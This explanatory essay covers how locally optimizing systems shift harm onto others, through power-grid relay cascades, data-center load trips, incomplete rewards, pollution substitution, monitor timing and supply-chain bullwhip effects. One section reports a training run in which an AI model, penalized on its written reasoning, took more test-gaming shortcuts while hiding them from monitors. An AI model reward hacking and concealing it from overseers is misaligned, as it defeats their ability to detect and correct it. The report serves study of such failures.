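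Even with a shared objective, the controllers can get stuck if their units draw on the same limited resource. Suppose two otherwise independent units each need 1 unit of cooling water, but the total supply is 0.6 and unit 1 has all of it. Unit 2's controller can't take any water while unit 1's plan stays fixed, and unit 1's controller would only increase the sum of squared shortfalls by giving some up while unit 2's plan stays fixed. The sum stays at 1.16, although an equal split would reduce it to 0.98. Stewart and colleagues show that the plant remains stable in such cases but may not reach the best result. They solve this by letting both controllers plan the use of the shared resource, so that either controller's plan can include a trade between the units.

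### Communication costs and nonlinear plants

Cooperation can require many messages. In *Iteration-Free Cooperative Distributed MPC through Multiparametric Programming*, Saini, Brahmbhatt and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 random plants of each size from two to five units. The most demanding time step took about 20 iterations on average in plants with two units and 66 in plants with five, where some runs reached the cap of 100. The researchers required the plans to agree almost perfectly before stopping, but the stability proof still holds if controllers stop much earlier, with some loss of performance.

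Their alternative is to calculate a formula in advance for each controller's best response to the others, then solve the formulas together. In the two-unit example, solving u₁ = (2.5 − 3u₂)/3.25 and u₂ = (2.5 − 3u₁)/3.25 together immediately gives u₁ = u₂ = 0.4. Real controllers have limits on their inputs, so each formula has many linear pieces, and the algorithm must find the right combination of pieces.

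With three units, checking every combination took 167 seconds on average, compared with 25 for standard cooperative control, which iterates. Saini and colleagues then searched only the pieces next to those used at the previous time step. For five units, this took 2.9 seconds, compared with 78 for the standard method. In *Explicit Distributed MPC*, Brahmbhatt, Ganesh and Avraamidou (2026) narrowed the search further and reduced average computing time by 98 percent compared with standard iteration, while exchanging data about once per time step. The work done in advance still grows exponentially with the number of units, and they left unstable and nonlinear plants to future research.

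A plant's layout can also reduce how much its controllers need to communicate. Rawlings and Stewart explain that if material flows in only one direction, each controller needs information only from the units directly before and after its own. Recycling complicates this because a downstream unit then affects an upstream one. They propose full communication among the units in a recycle loop and reduced communication elsewhere.

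The controllers in *Online Adaptive Clustering in Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead change their cooperating groups while the plant is running. In one simulated plant, the controllers separated completely after two time steps. In another, eight controllers split into two groups, also after two steps, and most were still cooperating as the plant approached its target. Fully decentralized control of the second plant could not satisfy all the limits at the start. Where the designs worked, their control costs were almost identical, so constant communication among all the controllers would have helped very little.

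Nonlinear plants are harder because averaging several acceptable plans may produce one that breaks a limit. In *Cooperative nonlinear distributed model predictive control with dissimilar control horizons*, Chanfreut, Maestre and colleagues (2024) add a supervisor that chooses how far to move from the old plans toward the new ones. They prove that the plans always respect the limits and that the predicted plant cost never rises. This guarantee is weaker than in the linear case, where the plans also converge to the centralized solution. Every controller must know the whole system's state, and the supervisor brings back some of the central control that the distributed design was meant to avoid.

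Chanfreut and colleagues also let each controller optimize a different number of future inputs. They simulated three masses connected by springs and kept the first controller's plan at 10 steps. Planning 8 steps for the second mass and 20 for the third worked about as well as planning 20 for both. Lengthening the plans from 8 steps to 12 helped more than from 20 to 24, so beyond some point the extra coordination may not justify the computing time.

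### Stability when the objectives stay separate

Owners who refuse to adopt a common objective may still accept a limit on their joint behavior. Tatarenko and Bemporad propose such a limit, a "stability filter" that takes the Nash equilibrium actions at each time step and checks whether they would bring the system closer to its resting point by at least a set proportion. If they would, the filter leaves them unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest set of permitted actions that would.

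If the system is linear and would be stable without any control, the filter can provably always find such actions, and the system provably converges. When the filter intervenes, some players could lower their own costs by deviating from its choice, but the possible gain shrinks to zero as the system settles. The proof does not cover outside disturbances. According to *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026), most research on coordinating controllers under uncertainty has assumed that the controllers share an objective.

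The filter ensures that the system settles, but not that it settles at a good point for the group, because that point is still an equilibrium of the players' separate objectives. In the two-unit example with effort costs, both units' costs were 18 percent higher at such an equilibrium than under a shared objective.

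## Equipment that protects itself by disconnecting from the grid

Equipment on a power grid can shift risk onto its neighbors without any prediction or planning. A protective relay measures voltage, current or frequency at one point. When the reading stays outside a set range for longer than a set time, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the equipment. Engineers call this a trip. Generators, transformers and power lines have relays, and large customers such as data centers have similar controls. After a trip, the equipment still connected must absorb the change almost immediately, because supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment.

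Many trips protect both the equipment and the rest of the grid. A short-circuited line can't deliver power, and leaving it connected would damage it and pull down the voltage for its neighbors. A trip shifts risk onto the rest of the grid when healthy equipment disconnects because of a disturbance elsewhere.

Relays follow fixed rules, so any optimizing happens beforehand, when an engineer chooses the settings, usually to protect one piece of equipment. A narrow operating range and a short delay before disconnecting reduce the expected damage to that equipment. If the engineer considers nothing else, the choice doesn't account for harm to the rest of the grid.

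### Three lines in numbers

Suppose three parallel lines carry power to a city. Each is rated for 100 units and carries 80, so the city receives 240. One line short-circuits, and its relay disconnects it. The other two now carry 120 each, which is above their rating, so their relays disconnect them too. The city loses all its power, although only one line had a fault.

If one of the two lines trips slightly before the other, the last line briefly carries 240, so each trip makes the next one more certain. Operators can prevent this by limiting the total flow to 200, a system-wide limit that no single line's relay could enforce.

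Lines heat up gradually, and many can carry 120 percent of their rating for some minutes. If the relays are set to allow this, operators have time to disconnect 40 of the city's 240 in demand, which brings both lines back to 100 and keeps the other 200 supplied. In exchange, the lines' owner accepts a few minutes of extra heating.

### Relay settings in the August 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that three high-voltage lines in Ohio had sagged into trees and short-circuited within 40 minutes of each other. Relays correctly disconnected them, and the power shifted to other lines, including a major one called Sammis–Star. That line had no short circuit, but its relay disconnected it anyway at about 4:06 p.m., and the blackout spread across the region in roughly seven minutes.

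The relay divided voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio falls sharply. But an overloaded line in a weakened grid also has low voltage and high current. If the voltage is 90 percent of normal and the current is 150 percent, the ratio is 60 percent of normal. A relay that trips below 65 percent will then disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it.

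The relay's setting was sensitive because this type of relay also serves as a backup for lines farther away, in case their own relays fail. It therefore has to respond to distant short circuits, which lower the ratio less than nearby ones do. A setting meant to protect neighbors from one hazard thus exposed them to another. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, afterwards told owners to check that such relays would not trip at 150 percent of a line's emergency current rating with the voltage at 85 percent. Those conditions give a ratio of about 57 percent, so the relay in the example would fail.

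### The overvoltage cascade in Spain and Portugal

Lines can also cause neighboring equipment to disconnect by changing the voltage, as generators did on April 28, 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, Bialek (2026) calls it the first major blackout caused by overvoltage.

The explanation depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, but lightly loaded ones can produce it. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, the grid lost that absorption and the lines carried less power, so the voltage rose at the remaining plants.

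Operators had already raised the voltage while damping two oscillations in power and voltage during the half hour before the blackout. Bialek describes how they reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France, which damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded. They also disconnected some reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had to reconnect reactors manually and had no time to do so in the final minute.

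A panel of 49 experts, mostly from grid operators and regulators, investigated the blackout. The timings below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
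| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Emergency systems then disconnected customers automatically, as designed. But those systems mainly guard against a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

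Some plants had disconnected too early. The panel found overvoltage settings below the limits in the applicable rules, and some relays acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. One such setting can cause plants that follow the rules to disconnect too. Suppose the voltage on a 400 kV network reaches 431 kV, each plant that disconnects raises it by 3 kV, and five plants have relays set to trip at 430, 433, 436, 439 and 442 kV. The first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to 434 kV, which trips the second, and so on until all five are off. If the first relay were set at 435 kV instead, none of them would trip.

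The real cascade is harder to attribute because the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group disconnected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. A plant's owner also may not control the relay that disconnects the plant. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that many renewable plants connect through substations owned by third parties, and that overvoltage protection disconnected those substations during the cascade.

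Spain's rules also left very little room for error. They allowed the voltage on the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV temporarily, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

The parties still disagree about who was responsible, and ENTSO-E states that the panel's report does not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, had called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". It denied any wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that Spain's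 competition regulator criticized the operator's role in April 2026 and opened 19 proceedings against power plants. The regulator opened more cases a week later but repeated that the blackout had several causes, according to Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout*. The panel's findings support that view, since they include weak voltage control by conventional power stations and slow manual switching as well as the early trips.

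### Data centers that switch to backup power

Customers can cause the same trouble as generators. When a large customer disconnects, the grid has too much generation, so the frequency rises. The lines also carry less power, so the voltage rises.

On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester short-circuited a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it. This one was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. Relays cleared all of them correctly. Even so, the data centers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

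Most of the loss came from a rule, used by many data centers, that switches them to backup power after three voltage disturbances in a minute and keeps them there until someone reconnects them manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours. Both rules make sense for their own equipment, since reconnecting a line quickly restores service after a temporary fault, and three dips in a minute may well mean that an outage is coming.

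Coase's point about reciprocal harm applies here, because either side could have prevented the loss. The data centers could have made their equipment's count of voltage dips less sensitive. The line's owner could have waited more than a minute between later attempts to reconnect the line, so that three dips never fell within the same minute, but customers would then have waited longer for the line to return to service after a temporary fault. NERC recommends that operators consider voltage-sensitive customers when they set up automatic reconnection.

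The 2024 event did no serious harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitors, which produce reactive power. But the amount of demand at risk of disconnecting was growing. On July 22, 2026, another 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data center demand switched to backup power. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, this raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Disconnections among the Spanish generators had likewise triggered more disconnections.

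Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest event of its kind there. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary figures of 67 seconds between the two waves and a peak frequency of 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned within half an hour. Some of the recovery came from overvoltage relays, which automatically disconnected capacitor banks as well. Disconnecting a capacitor lowers the voltage for its neighbors, whereas disconnecting a data center raises it. The same type of rule can therefore spread a disturbance or reduce it, depending on the equipment it protects.

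To the people running the data centers, both events may have looked like successes, since backup power is meant to keep the computers running. A later POWER Magazine article observes that the work generators and grid operators do to absorb the lost demand does not appear as a problem in the data center's event log. The behavior also occurs outside Virginia and in other kinds of computing. NERC (2026) has reviewed cryptocurrency mines that reduced their demand when the voltage dipped during correctly cleared faults.

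### Ride-through requirements

The usual remedy is a ride-through requirement, under which equipment must stay connected while voltage or frequency remains within a specified range, often for a specified time. Outside that range, the equipment may disconnect to protect itself. Bialek explains that in Spain, for example, protection must not disconnect a power plant while the voltage on the 400 kV network is below 435 kV. Wind and solar plants must also stay connected for a certain time when a short circuit makes the voltage drop suddenly.

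Voltage requirements work only if someone checks that plants' protection settings meet them. Spain already required plants to stay connected up to 435 kV when plants disconnected at lower voltages. The expert panel recommended that grid operators verify protection settings and investigate unexpected trips during normal operation, before similar trips contribute to a blackout. It also recommended that small solar installations be able to stay connected at high voltage, because rooftop systems had tripped too and operators could neither monitor nor control most of them.

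Rules for large customers are at an earlier stage. PJM compares the problem to one it had with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. In July 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of the year. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one the same month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

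Wharton's presentation describes this first phase as covering connection requirements and the data that grid planners need to model how these sites behave. The phase was not designed to set minimum ride-through levels, and work on ride-through is expected in 2027. Some regions are acting separately. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed reliability requirements for loads above 50 MW, with a separate class for those that include at least 25 MW of computing equipment. Texas has gone further. In November 2026 the first sites built to its new ride-through standard were about to start operating, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper, who runs the energy storage company ON.energy, argues that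 these sites prove firm rules need not slow construction. However, the sites can't show how well the standard works until they have been through a grid disturbance.

Owners object that staying connected exposes their equipment to damage. High voltage can break down insulation, and low voltage can stall or overheat the motors that drive cooling systems. NERC's incident review acknowledges that both computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage disturbances. A ride-through requirement shifts risk from the grid back to the owner, so it too can do more harm than it prevents.

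Some data centers can protect their computers during brief voltage dips without leaving the grid short of demand for hours. In one common design, batteries supply the computers during the dip, and the site returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, typically within milliseconds, unless a counting rule keeps it disconnected. Other sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone usually has to switch them back to the grid by hand.

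Sustained high voltage is harder to accommodate, because equipment that stays connected has to withstand it. To address this in Spain, the panel also asked the grid operator to keep the 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. Plants would still have to stay connected up to at least 435 kV, leaving a margin of 15 kV, so their equipment would rarely be exposed to the highest voltages it must be able to withstand.

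## Harm that moves into whatever is not measured

Grid operators can usually see a shifted disturbance within seconds because they measure voltage and frequency across the network. Harm is harder to trace when it moves into a variable that no one measures, or into one that is recorded but that no one's score includes. These variables often depend on the same time, money or materials as the scored ones, so pressure to improve the score takes resources away from them.

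### Three activities that share 30 hours

Suppose a workshop divides 30 staff hours a week among production, quality checks and machine maintenance. Each activity is worth the square root of the hours it receives, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best split is 10 hours each. But the manager's score counts only production and quality checks, so maximizing it puts 15 hours into each of those and none into maintenance.

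The table follows a workshop that starts with too much maintenance.

| Production | Quality checks | Maintenance | Manager's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 7.07 | 9.31 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Between the first two rows, the score and the true value rise together, so the manager could easily conclude that the score is a good one. After that, the score rises another 22 percent while the true value falls 18 percent. Most of the loss comes from the last five hours of maintenance, so anyone reviewing the system halfway through the decline would find little wrong.

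Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint, such as the 30 hours, limits how much of everything can exist at once. A robot maximizes a reward that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot's changes eventually settle, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum. The proof is that if any maintenance hours remained, the robot could raise its score by moving some of them to production, so its changes would not have settled.

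This isn't always disastrous. If the law required 8 hours of maintenance, the workshop would end at 11, 11 and 8 hours, and the true value would be only 0.3 percent below its best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when an incomplete reward can do unlimited damage, and found two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also have a minimum low enough that the loss there outweighs all the gains elsewhere. In the workshop, zero hours of maintenance puts the true value 18 percent below its best. If neglected machines could explode, the value of zero maintenance would be much lower than the square root gives.

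The first condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, as in the workshop. The theorem doesn't depend on how the robot searches for improvements, so a better search algorithm would not avoid the problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. Rewarding any other pair of attributes eventually does net harm too.

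### Updating the reward or limiting side effects

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that its reward omits. Every gain in reward is then a real gain, provided the reward values the included attributes correctly. In the workshop, this rule would keep maintenance from falling to zero, but it would also prevent a workshop that starts at 5, 5 and 20 hours from reaching 10 hours each. The rule is hard to apply because the robot has to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

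The other remedy is to let the person revise the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. At each revision, the person should reward the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of the shared resource. When production and quality checks have 5 hours each and the third activity has 20, those attributes are production and quality checks. Once all three activities have 10 hours, another hour is worth the same in each, and the person switches the robot off.

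Revising the reward is not enough to guarantee anything in the worst case, because a robot could cut maintenance drastically for a tiny gain in production before the person had time to react. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an omitted attribute only to put them to full use in a rewarded one. They also assume that it changes the world slowly compared with the interval between revisions and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to revise the reward.

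Under these assumptions, each round improves the state, but with many attributes the process may stop before reaching the best one. Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. At each revision, the person rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the robot holds all other attributes constant.

The person in this model can see every attribute at each revision, including those the reward omits. Revising the reward therefore helps when it omits a quantity that someone records. It can't help with a variable that nobody observes, because the person wouldn't know when to revise the reward.

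### Why weaker rewards can work better

Employers face the same problem when they can measure only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay fixed wages and offer such weak incentives. The standard explanation was that performance pay makes workers bear risks they would rather avoid. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most workers have several tasks, and that a stronger reward for one can draw effort away from the others. Their model can explain fixed wages even when employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

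Suppose a teacher spends 4 hours a day preparing pupils for tests, which the school can measure through their scores, and 4 hours teaching them to reason, which it can't. Each increase in a bonus for test scores makes the teacher work an hour longer and move an hour from reasoning to test preparation. The value to the pupils is the hours of test preparation multiplied by the hours of reasoning, so neither kind of teaching is worth anything without the other.

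| Strength of bonus | Hours on tests | Hours on reasoning | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works a longer day, which more than makes up for the hours shifted from one kind of teaching to the other. Doubling the bonus cancels the benefit, even before counting the cost of the bonus. If the teacher can't work longer, a bonus only shifts hours, and a fixed wage is best.

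An unmeasured task justifies weaker rewards only if neglecting it does enough damage. If the value were the sum of the hours spent on each task, every increase in the bonus would help, since the total working day grows. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that a strong incentive for one person doesn't pull effort from the other's work.

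Weakening rewards works on people because they weigh rewards against tiredness, professional pride and other motives. An optimizer that pursues only its score has no such motives. Halving every number in the workshop manager's score would still leave 15, 15 and 0 as the best result. The designer of such an optimizer has to add something that competes with the score, such as a penalty or a limit.

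*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explicitly compares gaps in an AI system's reward to gaps in contracts between people. Contracts never cover every outcome, and economists have long studied how to manage the gaps. The paper argues that AI researchers should likewise treat gaps in a reward as a fundamental problem, not merely as poor engineering.

### Air rules and water pollution

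Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulates and other pollutants in outdoor air. If a monitor exceeds a limit, the EPA can declare the county out of compliance, and the state must then tighten the rules for its factories and power plants. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) tested whether plants responded by releasing pollution in other ways.

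In the 2016 working paper, Gibson used data for 1992 to 2014 from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which large facilities report their yearly releases to air, water and land. He found that regulators concentrated on plants within about a kilometer of a monitor with readings over the limit, so he counted only those plants as regulated. He compared changes in their emissions with changes at other plants.

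Regulated plants cut their particulate emissions to air by 38 percent but increased their releases to water by 105 percent. Regulating an average plant also raised air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants by 11 percent, according to Gibson's published estimate. The earlier estimate, in the working paper, was 13 percent, enough to offset 57 percent of the reductions at regulated firms.

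Equipment that cleans exhaust can move pollution from the air into water. Wet scrubbers spray water and chemicals into the exhaust, and the pollutants end up in the liquid. Gibson cites a news report about a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality, then dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

The two percentages start from different amounts, so the 105 percent figure doesn't mean that more pollution entered the water than left the air. Gibson didn't estimate the harm to health, since there is little good research on what water pollution does to people. The air rules may well have done more good than harm overall.

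Three earlier studies, of chlorinated solvents, the iron and steel industry, and organic compounds from chemical plants, found no evidence that the Clean Air Act moved pollution into other media. Gibson argues that at least two of them missed the effect because they treated every plant in a non-compliant county as regulated. They also measured year-to-year changes, which understate a cut that happens once and then lasts. The results may also differ because the studies looked at different industries and pollutants.

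Gibson found that air emissions were roughly flat before regulation began and fell only afterwards. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a plant's unusually busy year pushed the nearby monitor over the limit and its emissions would have fallen again anyway. The data are a greater weakness, because firms usually report estimates from engineering models instead of direct measurements, and the inventory has no straightforward measure of how much each plant produces.

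The plants in this study reported their water releases to a federal database, so the releases were not strictly unmeasured. But the air limits didn't count them, and the water rules had gaps. Gibson's data include 689 chemicals, while the Clean Water Act's list of priority pollutants has only 126. In 2015 the EPA issued a rule on power plants' water discharges that specifically covers the waste from air pollution controls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of update to an incomplete objective.

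### Smokestacks and plants near the border

A taller smokestack can lower the pollution near a plant without reducing what the plant emits. Exhaust released higher up spreads out more before it reaches the ground, and the wind carries it farther. Gibson notes that a plant with tall stacks affects distant monitors more than nearby ones. Such a plant can help its own area meet a local limit while adding to pollution elsewhere. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that regulators could no longer give plants credit for the extra dispersion from excessively tall stacks when setting their emission limits.

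A plant's location can have the same effect. *Downwind and out* (2021) examines where power companies built coal plants in the United States. Many are near county or state borders, but this could be because plants need water and rivers often form borders. The study therefore compares the areas upwind and downwind of each plant within its own county and state. Plants tend to be on the side where the wind blows pollution out, which the need for water does not explain.

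Coal plants were significantly more likely to have the smaller area downwind. Natural gas plants, which face much less pressure over their emissions, showed no such tendency. The Clean Air Act had little effect on the pattern, so the pattern can't have been simply a response to that law. Local opposition to pollution might also have produced it.

*Downwind and Out* also simulated how pollution travels. For the vast majority of coal plants, nearly all of the pollution left the home county within six hours, and 50 to 75 percent left the home state within twelve. Much of it would cross borders wherever companies put the plants, so these percentages don't measure the effect of strategic siting.

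### Monitors that run one day in six

Pollution can also depend on when someone measures it. To save money, the EPA allows many sites to sample particulates only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings, which did not depend on the schedule, to compare monitored and unmonitored days around these sites from 2001 to 2013.

The satellite detected 1.6 percent less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and nearly disappeared after a period of clean air.

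Ordinary weekly patterns are an unlikely cause, since a six-day schedule falls on a different weekday each time. The gap also disappeared when a monitor closed, and Zou found none around sites that sampled every day. But the satellite passes only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air instead of the air people breathe at ground level.

Zou's evidence from monitors that closed suggests that polluters temporarily cut emissions on monitored days rather than postponing them to unmonitored ones. If so, residents got slightly cleaner air one day in six without getting dirtier air on the other five.

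The harm comes from the misleading record. During the study period, one standard required fine particulates to average below 15 micrograms per cubic meter over three years. Suppose a county's true average is 15.5, and its air is consistently 7 percent cleaner on monitored days than on other days. The monitor records an average of about 14.6, so the county meets the standard and its factories avoid stricter rules.

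Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. Officials face penalties if their county breaks the limits, and they can issue public air quality warnings that ask residents to reduce activities that pollute. Zou examined these warnings in 346 cities and metropolitan areas and found that officials were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day.

Daily sampling would remove the opportunity. The EPA estimated in 1993 that it cost about $41,000 per site each year, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. For roughly 600 sites, the difference is about $12 million a year. A random schedule would have removed the advance notice, but the EPA also wanted to avoid the cost of administering one.

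Even a continuous air monitor measures pollution only while it is on. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped recording when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone switched off a particular monitor on purpose.

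### A penalty on an AI model's written reasoning

Training can make a measurement less informative even while the monitor stays on. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

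Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports results from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

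A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took and did not mention the other 11. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them in the solutions, those 100 had become 126 by the end, of which the model mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about 10 percent, while unmentioned ones quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the hacking-related words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

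Models might also discuss shortcuts less as training goes on, even without a penalty. Google checked this with a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, because models often find more of them during ordinary training.

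This case differs somewhat from the workshop and the water pollution, where resources or pollutants moved from one quantity to another. Here the model's reasoning was the means of detecting shortcuts, and the penalty depended on what appeared in that reasoning. The model could lower the penalty by leaving out the telltale words while still taking the shortcut.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. But this may not remove all the pressure on the reasoning. If developers use it to find shortcuts and then penalize the solutions that contain them, a shortcut the model never mentions is still more likely to escape the penalty.

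## Orders that grow as they move up a supply chain

Companies can shift costs onto each other even when each measures its own business carefully, because few see much of the others' business. A shop that sells slightly more than usual may raise its order to the wholesaler by more than the extra sales. The wholesaler sees only the order and may raise its own by even more. Researchers call this growth in the variability of orders the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist at one end of a whip makes a large wave at the other. They measure it as the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. When that ratio is above 1, suppliers face bigger swings than those in customer demand, so they have to hold extra stock, pay for overtime or keep spare capacity that often stands idle.

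Each step toward this result is sensible. Deliveries take time, so a shop aims to have enough goods in stock or on order to cover expected sales until a new order could arrive, plus some safety stock. After a week of high sales, it raises its forecast, which raises this target. Its next order must replace what it sold and also meet the higher target, so the order grows by more than sales did. When sales return to normal, the target falls and the shop orders less than it sells.

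### One good week in numbers

Suppose a retailer normally sells 100 cases a week, forecasts from the average of the last five weeks and waits two weeks for a delivery. It aims to have two weeks of forecast sales in stock or on order, plus a fixed safety stock. If it sells 110 cases one week, the average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so it orders 114. Five weeks later the 110-case week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the retailer orders 96.

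Each company further up the chain follows the same rule but sees only its own customer's orders. If we ignore the time orders take to travel, the swings grow as follows.

| | Good week | Five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 100 |
| Retailer orders | 114 | 96 |
| Wholesaler orders | 120 | 89 |
| Distributor orders | 127 | 76 |
| Factory produces | 138 | 56 |

Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much variance this rule adds. If L is the delivery delay and p is the number of periods in the average, each order equals

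(1 + L/p) × the latest demand − (L/p) × the demand that has just dropped out of the average.

When demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of orders is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients, which is

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound, because a safety stock that changes with the forecast adds further variance. With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12 for one company. Over four companies it is at least 2.12⁴, or about 20. (For the exact rule in the table it is about 38, because the orders that reach the upper companies are no longer independent from week to week.)

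If all four companies forecast from customers' actual purchases, the factory's ratio depends on the combined delay of 8 weeks and is 1 + 3.2 + 5.12, or about 9.3. In the example, the factory would produce 126 cases and later 84, instead of 138 and 56. Sharing this information greatly reduces the swings but doesn't eliminate them, because when the forecast rises, the companies still have to increase eight weeks' worth of stock and deliveries to match.

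Cutting each delay to a week also lowers the four-company bound, from 20 to 4.8. With the original delays, averaging over 20 weeks instead of five lowers it to 2.2, but the retailer then takes longer to notice a lasting change in sales.

The formula assumes that average demand never changes. In that case the retailer gains nothing by revising its forecast and would do better to order exactly what it sold, so the swings in its orders are a mistake. If average demand shifts from time to time, revising the forecast protects the retailer from running out, and its supplier bears the swings. The retailer then acts like the tank controller that holds its own level steady by passing each surge to the next unit.

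### Four causes

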